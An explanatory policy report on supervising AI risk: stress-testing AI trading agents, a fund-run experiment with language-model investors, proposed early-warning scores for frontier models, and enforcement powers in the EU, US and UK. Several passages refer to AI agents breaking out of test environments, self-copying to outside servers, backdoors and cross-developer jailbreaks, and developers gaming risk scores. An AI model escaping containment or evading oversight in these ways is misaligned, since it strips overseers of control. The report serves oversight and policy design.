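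The Bank of England has not decided whether to devote its next "system-wide exploratory scenario" to AI. These exercises test how banks, insurers, funds and other firms affect each other in a crisis. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a reprint of an October Bloomberg report, relies on three unnamed people. One said that AI turmoil was among the options, another that the Bank had made no decision, and the third that subjects other than AI were possible.

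The current system-wide exercise, on private markets, uses a scenario in which the valuations of AI companies fall and AI development slows. This tests what happens when investors lose money on AI, but not what happens when a widely used model stops working or when many AI agents sell the same assets.

### Simulating agents that sell together

The Bank is using simulation to study the last of these possibilities. In her April letter, Breeden described work with foreign counterparts on the conditions in which AI agents might "herd", meaning that they trade alike and make a market crisis worse. She suggested also exploring whether giving agents different objectives, which take account of public policy, would reduce the danger.

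In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, launched *Project Logos* with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. In the project, agents based on language models manage portfolios in an artificial market. The BIS's outline (2026) includes plans to compare these agents with ones that follow simple fixed rules, look for the reasons why agents behave alike, and try out ways to change that behaviour.

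Regulators have some time to experiment. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in systemically important financial functions limited so far. But the committee also thinks agents could eventually speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to react.

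A supervisor could start by giving 100 trading agents the same portfolio, showing them a false report that a large bank was in trouble, and counting how many sold the bank's shares in the first minute. It would then repeat the experiment with half of the agents on a different model, and again with a delay before each sale. In one study that Ren and colleagues review, 69% of fake news items reached a trading agent's decision and 26.7% changed its trade. Agents can make different decisions when given the same information, so the supervisor would need to run each version many times.

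### "Ex Machina": AI investors and a run on a fund

*Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, reports a completed experiment on a simpler problem. AI investors played a game in which each had to decide whether to withdraw its money early from a mutual fund.

The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Twenty of them never withdraw, and the other 30 choose between redeeming their share now, which pays 1, and staying. To pay those who redeem, the fund has to sell assets at a discount, using up 1.25 of assets for every 1 it pays out. The investors who stay bear the loss. A number called *θ* (theta), between 0 and 1, measures how strong the fund's investments are. If *W* other investors redeem, staying pays

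(50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*) × 2*θ*

When *θ* is 0.6, an investor who stays gets 1.2 if nobody else redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 others do. It should stay if it expects most of the others to stay, and redeem if it expects a run. The same is true for any *θ* between 0.5 and about 0.77. Redeeming is always better below that range, and staying is always better above it.

Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of AI investor at 25 values of *θ*. The first kind used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program estimates what each action pays and adjusts the estimate after each round, without seeing the formula. These investors trained for 500,000 rounds, in 25 separate runs. The second kind used a language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, which received the rules in writing, reasoned about them and made one decision. Each investor was a separate request to the model,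 and the researchers repeated the whole exercise three times. Another language model then sorted R1-0528's written reasoning by its assumptions about the other investors.

| Version of the game | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| All investors know *θ* | All redeem below about 0.56 and all stay above it | Split between redeeming and staying in the middle range |
| The fund may default | Redeem far too often, even above 0.77 | Almost no change |
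| Each investor gets its own slightly wrong estimate of *θ* | Redeem more than theory predicts when the estimates are less precise | Close to what theory predicts |

In the first version, the language-model investors disagreed although they had all received the same prompt. At a *θ* of 0.55, some stayed because they reasoned that the others would see the benefit of staying together, while others redeemed because they assumed that the rest would play safe or choose at random. Both arguments were reasonable, but the investors had no shared reason to prefer one.

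In the second version, *θ* was the probability that the fund paid out. If it defaulted, everyone who had stayed got nothing. The average return was the same as before, so an investor maximising only its average return should not have changed its behaviour. The language models' behaviour did not change, but the Q-learning investors became much too cautious.

The reason is how the investors learn. Staying is worth 1.6 on average when *θ* is 0.8 and nobody redeems. Each default cuts a learner's estimate by 10%, so five in a row would take it from 1.6 to 0.94, less than the certain 1 from redeeming. The learner then mostly redeems, so it rarely gets the evidence that would correct its mistake. Psychologists call this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat that was burned by a hot stove and then avoided cold ones too. When the researchers made defaults less severe but kept the average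 return the same, the investors redeemed much less. Making the investors learn more slowly only delayed the problem.

Private information had the opposite effect on the language models. When each investor received its own estimate of *θ*, all of them reasoned that the others would redeem below some cut-off. At a true *θ* of 0.55, with errors of up to 0.05 in either direction, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their estimates differed, even though they reasoned the same way.

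The most useful result for a supervisor is that the type of AI changed the outcome even though the fund and the incentives stayed the same. Two funds with identical accounts could therefore face quite different risks of a run. Anand and colleagues want firms to report which types of AI they use and how they trained them. A supervisor could ask for this in the part of a regular return that covers models in use.

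The experiment does not show how likely a run is at any real fund. It has no market prices, no news and no manager who could suspend withdrawals. All the investors in each simulation were of the same type, whereas a real fund would have a mix of people and different AI systems. DeepSeek's model was also the only language model in the main experiment, and newer ones may behave differently. The language models chose the equivalent of redeeming less often when the researchers removed every mention of funds and investors from the prompt. A similar study, *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), states that its results "are not forecasts of real-world financial crises".

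### Arbitrary scenarios, old scenarios and false comfort

A supervisor who invents a disaster can choose one that everyone will survive, and we have no record of AI crises to show that a one-day outage is a more sensible test than a ten-day one. Reverse stress tests reduce this problem because the supervisor chooses only the outcome, then searches for every combination of faults that would produce it. The choice of outcome is still partly arbitrary. In the payments example, a limit of 65% instead of 50% would have made A's failure look acceptable even on the corrected map. The supervisor should therefore try several limits and publish its reasons for the one it uses.

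AI scenarios also date quickly. Breeden (2026) noted in *Agents of change* that the length of software task that AI models can complete was doubling about every four months in 2024, and said that advances in spring 2026 had surprised the Bank. At the 2024 pace, task length would grow roughly thirteenfold in the 15 months or so that the current CORST takes from launch to published findings. A scenario based on which firms depend on which supplier lasts longer than one based on what an AI attacker can do, which may be obsolete before the results are published. The supervisor can also rerun the calculation for a supplier scenario in an afternoon when firms send new data.

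False comfort is the most serious of the three dangers. In July 2010, Ireland's two largest banks passed a European stress test. Four months later, the country needed an international bailout, largely because of its banks. AI tests could mislead in the same way, especially if firms volunteer for them, know the date and prepare for a scenario they already know. A supervisor should publish the weaknesses it finds and check later whether the firm has fixed them, and it should avoid announcing that a firm has "passed".

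The best argument for these tests is that they can be useful without any estimate of how likely a disaster is. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* assumes that disruptions will sometimes happen and concentrates on limiting the damage. The pharmacies' telephone plan will fail whenever all ten need it at once, whether that happens next week or in twenty years, and the missing supplier behind model B is worth finding in either case.

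This argument is strongest when the repair is cheap. If an outage would cost €100 million, a €2 million fallback is worth buying as long as it has at least a 2% chance of preventing one outage during its life. A duplicate system that costs €500 million would have to prevent five outages to be worth buying. A supervisor that wants to require the duplicate system needs some evidence of how often outages happen, which an invented scenario cannot provide.

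## Can reports and audits be combined into warning indicators and automatic requirements?

A supervisor needs some sign that the risk is high or rising before it requires an expensive safeguard. Incident reports, data returns and audits can contain such signs, but they may go to different officials, and it may be no one's duty to act on them. Mehta proposes a system that would turn these signs into scores and tie the scores to requirements.

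The proposed system covers only models that developers use internally, which are often the most capable versions and among the least regulated. One half sends urgent findings to people who can respond, and the other scores each model and sets the controls its developer must apply. The system has not yet been implemented, and Mehta suggests starting with a voluntary pilot.

### From finder to defender

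Mehta takes the reporting route from *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), which models it on how security researchers disclose software flaws. A finder, such as a company tester or outside evaluator, discovers that a model can do something dangerous. A coordinator in government collects the findings, judges their urgency and forwards them to defenders, the agencies and companies that can reduce the danger.

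Suppose a developer's testers discover in March that an internal model can break into the software that controls water pumps. The coordinator passes the evidence to a group of cybersecurity defenders, and the water companies repair the software before the developer releases the model in June. Without this warning, the companies might not learn of the weakness until someone used it to attack them.

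In Mehta's version, finders would report dangerous abilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches such as model theft, and alignment failures such as a hidden backdoor. Four groups of defenders would plan in advance their first steps, such as cutting a model off from the network. Developers' staff could serve in these groups but would have to step aside when a report concerned their own company.

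Kraprayoon and colleagues estimated that a coordinating office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or up to about 67 reports a year per employee. The number of reports will depend partly on how clearly the rules define a dangerous ability. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) warn in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* that a vague definition can lead some companies to report too much because they fear liability for staying silent, and others to report too little because they are unsure whether legal protections cover what they send.

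They also found that no part of the US government was clearly responsible for handling newer risks such as autonomy and deception. Mehta adds that the federal testing body has concentrated on cyber, biological and chemical dangers. A finding about loss of control could therefore reach the coordinator and not be passed on.

### The same weakness at several companies

A coordinator that hears from every developer can notice patterns that no single company could. Mehta's system would issue a warning if the same type of jailbreak worked against models from two or more developers within a set period, or if several developers crossed the same danger threshold at about the same time. The coordinator would also track what the developers have in common, including model designs, training data, cloud providers, test suites, software tools and employees who move between them.

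Some of this information is hard to get. Kraprayoon and colleagues would keep model designs and training data out of the reports, because thieves could use them to build competing systems. Mehta also wants to leave out commercially sensitive details, but the coordinator can't tell whether two developers share training data if neither describes it. Developers could partly solve this by submitting a digital fingerprint of every dataset. Matching fingerprints would reveal a shared dataset without revealing its contents, but only if the copies were identical.

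Signals can also arise by coincidence. Suppose six developers each have an independent 10% chance of discovering one type of jailbreak in any quarter. Two or more will discover it in about 11% of quarters, even if their models have nothing in common. The coordinator should ask the other developers to test for the weakness before concluding that it has a common cause. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a similar centre that would send reports of AI flaws to everyone affected.

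A real case in late 2026 followed much the same steps. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, which urged organisations to move faster to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses. Both companies brought their own moves forward to the first half of 2027. Mehta's coordinator would look for patterns like two developers making such discoveries within months, which suggests that others could soon do the same.

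The case shows that companies will sometimes report a dangerous discovery without a formal scheme. But reporting these weaknesses carried little risk of punishment, because they were in the world's cryptography and not in the companies' own conduct. Early warnings are mainly meant to give defenders time, and outsiders cannot measure how much time these reports gave because the companies are withholding exactly when they made the discoveries.

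### Three scores for each model

Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it were misaligned:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the effective computing power used in training. *A* is the model's autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry so far. *R* is its reach, where 1 is the most widely deployed model. A powerful model with no connection to anything else would score close to zero. Since a developer can connect it quickly, Mehta sets a small minimum *R* for highly capable models.

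Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model to find its faults. It multiplies each tester's hours by one weight for independence and another for access. The access weight is 1 for testers who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can fine-tune it, 0.4 for those who can only query it but at a higher rate than usual, and 0.2 for those with ordinary access.

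The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. A standard set of tests, including hostile prompts and long tasks, checks whether the model keeps refusing harmful requests, following its policies and using its tools with restraint. The score runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

### Scoring a hypothetical model

Mehta applies the scores to an invented research agent called Model X.

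| Input | Best estimate | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3 × 10²⁶ operations | – | The developer disclosed it |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.85 | The agent has many tools and works on long tasks, but cannot deploy code by itself |
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.25 | Only about 400 researchers use it, but it writes to a system that feeds the company's products |

The best estimates give Model X an ECAR of 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵, which is below the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. But Mehta bases the requirement on the top of each range, which gives 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25, or about 6.4 × 10²⁵, and puts the model in the strictest tier. When a developer discloses less, the ranges widen and the requirement becomes stricter.

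The range for reach affects the result more than the range for autonomy does. Mehta attributes the result to the autonomy range, which widened because the developer did not fully disclose the agent's tools. But if the developer proved that autonomy was exactly 0.70, the score would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. If it proved instead that reach was exactly 0.15, the score would fall to about 3.8 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. A coordinator should tell developers which missing fact raises their score most, since otherwise they may disclose the wrong one.

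Testers spent 1,680 hours on Model X, but only 588 count.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| An outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The minimum for the strictest tier is 1,000, so Model X needs more testing. Its robustness score of 0.62 is also below the minimum of 0.75, because it refuses harmful requests reliably in single prompts but less reliably during long tasks. The combined score doesn't show that difference, since a model that scored 0.95 on single prompts and 0.29 on long tasks would average 0.62, the same as one that scored 0.62 on both. For a research agent that mostly performs long tasks, the supervisor should look at the two results separately.

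Four controls follow from the scores:

- The model may send data only to approved destinations.
- It loses its connection to the system that feeds the company's products until an independent audit is complete.
- The developer may not add users or tools.
- Independent evaluators must test the model before the coordinator reconsiders its tier.

All the weights, scores and thresholds are illustrative, and no developer or regulator has tried the system. Nobody knows whether models that score 0.80 for robustness cause fewer accidents than models that score 0.62. The example is good evidence that the rules can produce a definite answer, but not that the answer would be right.

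### Rules borrowed from banks

Mehta borrows six mechanisms from bank supervision, most of which have at least a partial counterpart in AI already.

| For banks | Mehta's version for AI | What already exists, according to Mehta |
|---|---|---|
| More capital for riskier loans | More testing, audits and restrictions for riskier deployments | No full equivalent |
| Stricter rules for banks whose failure would hurt many others | Stricter rules for "systemically important AI institutions" | The EU's category of models with systemic risk |
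| Extra capital when credit is booming | Tighter controls when capabilities surge | Nothing |
| Standard public disclosures | Publication of computing use, safety results and incident counts | Some EU duties and voluntary reports |
| Plans for an orderly closure | Plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model | Some company policies, though Anthropic replaced its earlier commitments to pause in 2026 |
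| Technical experts at the central bank | A government unit with machine-learning experts | Government institutes in Britain and the US, and the EU's AI Office |

The third mechanism, the countercyclical capital buffer, most directly addresses risk building up across a whole system. Under the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), a national authority compares the ratio of credit to GDP with its long-term trend. If credit has grown too fast, the authority can require banks to hold extra capital of up to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier loans more heavily.

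Mehta's counterpart to the credit figure is a Capability Surge Index, which tracks how fast ECAR is rising across the most important developers. It also tracks two faster signals: models crossing danger thresholds set in advance, and rapid gains on standard tests of AI agents. Controls would tighten during a surge and relax when progress slowed. Mehta expects rules to survive changes of government better if they visibly relax at times than if they only tighten.

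But bank buffers and AI restrictions serve different purposes. Extra bank capital absorbs losses, so authorities let banks use it in a crisis. The Basel Committee treats any slowing of the credit boom as a useful side effect. Restrictions on an AI model do not absorb losses, and a supervisor would want to tighten them in a crisis. Their main purpose would be to slow the build-up of risk, and experience with bank buffers offers less support for that use.

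Mehta acknowledges four other ways in which the analogy fails. Capability has no balance sheet to audit, in which assets must equal liabilities plus capital. The risk has no market price, whereas a troubled bank's lenders start demanding higher interest long before it collapses. AI capabilities can change within weeks, while credit booms last for years. Banks normally get up to 12 months' notice of a higher buffer, and at the 2024 pace, the length of task that AI can complete would grow eightfold in that time.

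Finally, unlike finance, AI has no lender of last resort. If other defences fail, a central bank can supply the financial system with large amounts of money, but no institution has a comparable way to reverse the spread of a misaligned AI system.

Mehta also raises the objection that ratios and tiers could look rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking. Mehta replies that pilots would test and correct the scores, which are not yet reliable measurements. That is a reasonable answer for a pilot, but a government could not rely on that answer if it gave the scores legal force before the pilot had finished.

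### How developers could game the scores

Regulators score the largest banks by their importance to the financial system, traditionally using year-end figures. The ECB (2023) found solid evidence of "window dressing", in which banks shrink some activities just before the measurement date. In 2024, the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead, according to BusinessLIVE's *Regulator takes action against big banks manipulating capital rules* (2024).

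An AI developer could do something similar by disconnecting an agent from the company's products on the last day of each quarter. If the agent's reach was 0.25 for 89 days and 0.02 on the last day, a quarter-end measurement would give 0.02, while the average would be about 0.25. This is why Mehta would use measurements over a period. But an average can hide a short peak. A model with a reach of 1 for three days and 0.05 for the other 87 would average only 0.08, so developers should report the highest value too.

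Banks have also chosen favourable assumptions when calculating their own risk. Newer Basel rules prevent a bank's result from falling below 72.5% of what a standard method would give. Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, and wants developers to disclose both their own score and the standard one, with penalties for misreporting. A supervisor should be careful about copying the 72.5% figure, because it could still leave a model in too low a tier. If the standard score for Model X were 6.4 × 10²⁵ and its developer claimed 3.15 × 10²⁵, the rule would raise the claim only to about 4.6 × 10²⁵, still below the strictest tier.

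Test hours may be the easiest score to inflate. Model X is 412 weighted hours short of the minimum, which its developer could make up with 1,373 more hours of testing by its own staff. Ten employees could do that in under four weeks, perhaps by repeating attacks that had already failed. Mehta suggests discounting duplicate work, but a separate minimum for independent testing would be simpler and harder to get around.

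### When the frontier moves

ECAR measures autonomy and reach relative to the most extreme systems in the industry, so even if every developer is honest, a model's score can fall only because another company has built something more dangerous.

If a rival releases an agent twice as autonomous as any before it, the top of Model X's autonomy range falls from 0.85 to 0.425, even though Model X has not changed. Its conservative ECAR drops from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and it leaves the strictest tier. If every developer's models become twice as autonomous, all the autonomy scores stay the same, so the ECAR part of the surge index does not change during what may be the largest surge in years.

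The index's two faster signals might still detect the change. Mehta considers the moving scale an advantage for supervising a whole system. There is a case for this view, because on a fixed scale almost every new model would eventually fall into the strictest tier. A relative score is also a sensible way to decide which developers deserve the most attention this year.

A relative score cannot show whether the total risk is rising. Economists deal with a similar problem by measuring output in the prices of a fixed year, so that inflation does not look like growth. A coordinator could give the most autonomous system of 2026 a score of 1 and measure later systems against it, so that they might score 2 or 5. It would use the relative score to compare developers and the fixed score to follow the industry over time.

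### How many alarms would be real

Even a good indicator can produce mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose that risk builds up in 2% of quarters. An alarm sounds in 90% of those quarters, but also in 5% of the others. In 1,000 quarters, the results would be:

| | Risk is building up | Risk is not building up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |
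| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms (about 27%) are real. A supervisor would get a false alarm about once every five years and a real one about once every 14 years. The alarm is still informative because it raises the estimated chance of a build-up from 2% to 27%, while a quarter without an alarm lowers it to about 0.2%.

The effect of combining indicators depends on how many must give a warning before the supervisor acts. With two independent indicators of the same quality, a supervisor who waited for both to give a warning would find that 87% of alarms were real, but would miss 19% of build-ups instead of the 10% missed with one. With three, a supervisor who reacted to any one of them would miss almost no build-ups, but only about 12.5% of alarms would be real. Mehta's system is closer to the second approach, because a poor result for either testing or robustness is enough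 to raise the requirement. Real indicators would be less independent than these, since many would draw on the same developers' reports.

Whether 27% is good enough depends on how much the response costs. If acting on a real alarm would prevent €100 million of harm, a 27% chance that the alarm is real justifies spending up to about €27 million. A month's freeze on new tools might cost less than that, but stopping all training would almost certainly cost more. Drehmann and Juselius (2013), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crisis*, likewise argue that indicators should be judged by the decisions they have to support, including the costs and benefits of acting. They found that the gap between credit and its trend, and a measure of borrowers' debt payments, consistently outperformed the alternatives.

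Researchers could make that comparison because many countries have had banking crises. For AI, nobody can yet estimate the 90% or the 5%. If build-ups occur in 2% of quarters, a supervisor would wait 12.5 years on average to observe one, by which time the indicator would probably be obsolete. Mehta's planned exercises would measure how quickly people respond to a simulated alarm, but not how often real alarms would be correct. A supervisor could learn more about accuracy by checking whether the scores predict smaller and more frequent events, such as agents taking unauthorised actions.

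### Automatic triggers and public decisions

An automatic trigger tightens controls as soon as an indicator crosses a fixed threshold. It is fast, and developers cannot lobby officials to ignore it. But it also tightens controls when the indicator is wrong, and it encourages developers to stay just below the threshold. An alternative is a public decision, in which officials consider the indicator with other evidence and explain what they have done.

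Under the Basel Committee's rules for the countercyclical buffer, authorities must consider the credit-to-GDP figure and explain their decisions publicly, but they don't have to follow the figure. It can mislead, for example by rising in a recession because GDP has fallen. An AI score could similarly mislead if robustness appeared to drop because the coordinator had introduced harder tests.

In Europe, this system left banks with little extra capital when they needed it. The ECB and ESRB's *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025) notes that the buffer was only 0.3% of risk-weighted assets in the EU at the end of 2019. When the pandemic came, relief measures freed €140 billion of capital in the euro area, but only €12 billion of it came from this buffer. This was partly because officials were slow to act and partly because they were watching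 for credit booms rather than shocks such as a pandemic. By January 2025, 17 European countries had adopted a policy of requiring some buffer even in normal times. An AI supervisor could similarly keep basic controls in place permanently and use indicators only to decide on additional ones.

Mehta combines the two kinds of trigger. Scores measured over weeks or months set a model's basic requirements, and a dangerous test result can tighten them at once. For the industry as a whole, the surge index would require the coordinator to make a public decision but would not determine what that decision is. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have all frontier developers stop certain work if tests found sufficiently dangerous abilities. A false alarm would therefore be very disruptive. Apollo Research suggests a more gradual approach, in which developers share early signs of a dangerous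 ability well before it reaches a red line.

Given the false-alarm figures, automatic triggers are better suited to minor, temporary measures, while disruptive ones are better left to public decisions. For example, each alarm could automatically stop developers from adding tools or users for 30 days, and the freeze would then end unless officials publicly renewed it. With the alarm in the table, developers would lose about six days a year on average to false alarms. Officials would have a month to find out whether an alarm was real before deciding on anything more drastic, such as disconnecting a model that other systems depend on.

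Public decisions are harder when the evidence is secret. On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies announced the cryptographic discoveries in *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* and assessed that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks that same day to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) complained that the government would not identify the affected algorithms, while the experts who knew more were sworn to secrecy.

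Officials had a good reason to withhold details that might help attackers. They could still have agreed on one message that explained who needed to act, by when, and why work had to start right away even though the threat was not immediate. A coordinator could draft such messages in advance for each level of alarm and rehearse them with the agencies that would send them.

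## What can a supervisor do with a warning, and who checks the supervisor?

Supervisors have sometimes found a problem without getting anyone to fix it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, later concluded that its staff had not done enough to make the bank act on them. A supervisor of AI companies could make the same mistake, and in some countries it would have no legal power to make companies act on its warnings.

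### From a question to a fine

A supervisor can respond to a warning in eight main ways, which the table lists roughly from mild to severe. The speeds are judgements, because AI supervisors have hardly used most of these powers yet.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Speed | Can the supervisor undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | A concern | Hours or days | Yes, though the firm learns what worries the supervisor |
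| Compelled documents | A reason within the supervisor's legal task | Weeks | Partly: the supervisor cannot unlearn a trade secret |
| Ordered tests | Signs that the firm's own evidence is missing or poor | Weeks or months | Yes |
| Required fixes | A specific fault, and reason to expect the fix to work | Days for a filter, months for retraining | Usually |
| Limits on use | A danger that comes from particular tools, users or tasks | Hours or days after the order | Yes |
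| Suspension | A serious danger that a narrower limit would not contain | Seconds or hours after the order | Yes, but customers do not get back the lost time |
| Withdrawal | Strong evidence that the developer cannot fix the danger | Hours for a hosted model; never complete for published parameters | For a hosted model, yes, though customers may have left |
| Fine | Proof of a breach, after a hearing | Often years | Yes: a court can cancel it and the firm gets its money back |

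Suppose a supervisor hears that an accounting agent used by 3,000 firms sometimes pays invoices twice. The supervisor asks the developer how often this happens, and the developer says once in 100,000 payments. The supervisor demands the logs and finds a rate of once in 8,000. A test then shows that the fault occurs when the connection to the bank drops. The supervisor orders a repair and, in the meantime, requires a person to approve every payment above €1,000. If the double payments continue, the supervisor can suspend the payment function. It would withdraw the whole agent only if the developer could not fix the fault.

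In an emergency, the supervisor has no time to work through the list. If an agent appears to be copying itself to outside servers, the supervisor may have to suspend it before investigating. Suppose a suspension costs €4 million a day, a real danger would cause €20 million of harm a day, and finding out whether the danger is real takes three days. With a 30% chance that it is real, leaving the agent running for those three days costs 0.3 × 3 × €20 million = €18 million on average, while suspending it costs 3 × €4 million = €12 million, so suspension is the better choice. Permanent withdrawal would be premature, because the supervisor will know in three days whether it is necessary.

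### Why withdrawal works only for hosted models

When customers reach a model through its developer's servers, the developer can cut them all off at about the same time by no longer answering requests. The supervisor can check by sending a request of its own. However, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) cites experts who point out that large models run in data centres around the world, that engineers design these to have no single point of failure, and that the developer may not control all of them. A withdrawal order should therefore also bind the cloud companies that host the model, though it would not stop anyone from running a stolen copy.

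A developer that has published a model's parameters cannot switch the model off, because every download is a complete working copy. A supervisor can order the developer and the main hosting sites to remove the files. That prevents new downloads from those sites, but existing copies remain, and anyone who has one can post it again. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes Chinese developers' open-weight models as easy to adopt and difficult to control once released.

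The supervisor can still reduce ordinary use. Suppose 10,000 organisations run an open-weight model, and 9,500 of them are law-abiding businesses that would obey an order to stop. But the other 500 would probably include nearly everyone who wanted the model for crime.

Tests and restrictions therefore have to come before publication. A developer could offer a model only through its own servers for the first six months, while outside testers fine-tuned it to find out what users could turn it into. The developer could still withdraw the model during those months. But researchers and small firms that need to run the model themselves would have to wait.

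### The EU's powers and its first case

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. On paper, it can use every response in the table.

The European Commission can demand documents and information, as its *Article 91* page sets out. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The law firm CMS noted that the draft rules for these evaluations let the Commission require access to source code, model parameters and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The final rules, summarised on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, came into force on 10 August.

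According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores a request can be fined. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments.

The article is oddly worded. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Yet it can order withdrawal, a harsher step, whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". The provision on ordering compliance refers to Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation and legal representation, but not to Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. A developer whose safety work was poor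 could therefore argue that the Commission had to finish an evaluation before ordering it to improve.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a developer with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of it. The European Commission's *Article 101* page explains that the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before imposing a fine, and that the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

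According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, the Commission cannot enforce the rules until August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025. Developers replace their leading models several times a year, so this delay matters less than it seems to.

The first case concerns the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's first requests went to the makers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc,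 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and that formal proceedings might open that month or in January.

The companies could seriously argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers both incidents, since they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the companies won, the EU's strongest powers would not cover the period when an untested model is most likely to do something unexpected.

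### Subpoenas and kill switches in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection agency, sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The agency also planned to compel executives to answer questions and to send demands to other AI organisations. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, which reported that the investigation dates back to the summer (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

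The FTC has no special authority over AI. It can act against conduct that is unfair or deceptive to consumers, which explains its interest in marketing. If a company advertised that its models could not leave their test environments, and its engineers knew otherwise, the agency would have a fairly ordinary deception case. It would be much harder to act against a company that had made no such claim, particularly if the company's AI agents had harmed another business and no consumer had lost money.

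The agency can get strong remedies, but usually through a settlement or a trial. In December 2023, it reached a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The company had stopped using the system more than three years before the settlement.

Several politicians want something faster. Stan describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. In September, Senator Rand Paul blocked a rival bill from Senator John Kennedy that would leave control of the switch with the companies. That month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order telling state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works.

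In October, the White House task force behind the voluntary accord with AI companies announced that companies must report and remedy incidents immediately. Curi calls this an industry-wide mandate, but without a statute it may be hard to enforce against a company that refuses.

### The ten British gaps

Britain has an excellent testing institute and almost no power to act on its results. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November 2026 and identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements:

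1. No definition of unacceptable harm or of the level of risk that society will tolerate.
2. No statutory right of access to models.
3. No independent check on companies' safety claims.
4. Weak controls on training, containment and internal use before release.
5. No duty to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. No mandatory incident reporting.
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
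9. Inadequate liability and compensation.
10. Weak protection for whistleblowers.

The second and seventh gaps limit what the AI Security Institute can achieve. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will get access to a new model before release, or that any action will follow if the institute and the company disagree about whether the model is safe. If the institute's testers concluded that a model could help an amateur attack the power grid, and the developer still planned to release it, the testers could argue with the developer and warn ministers, but they could not stop the release.

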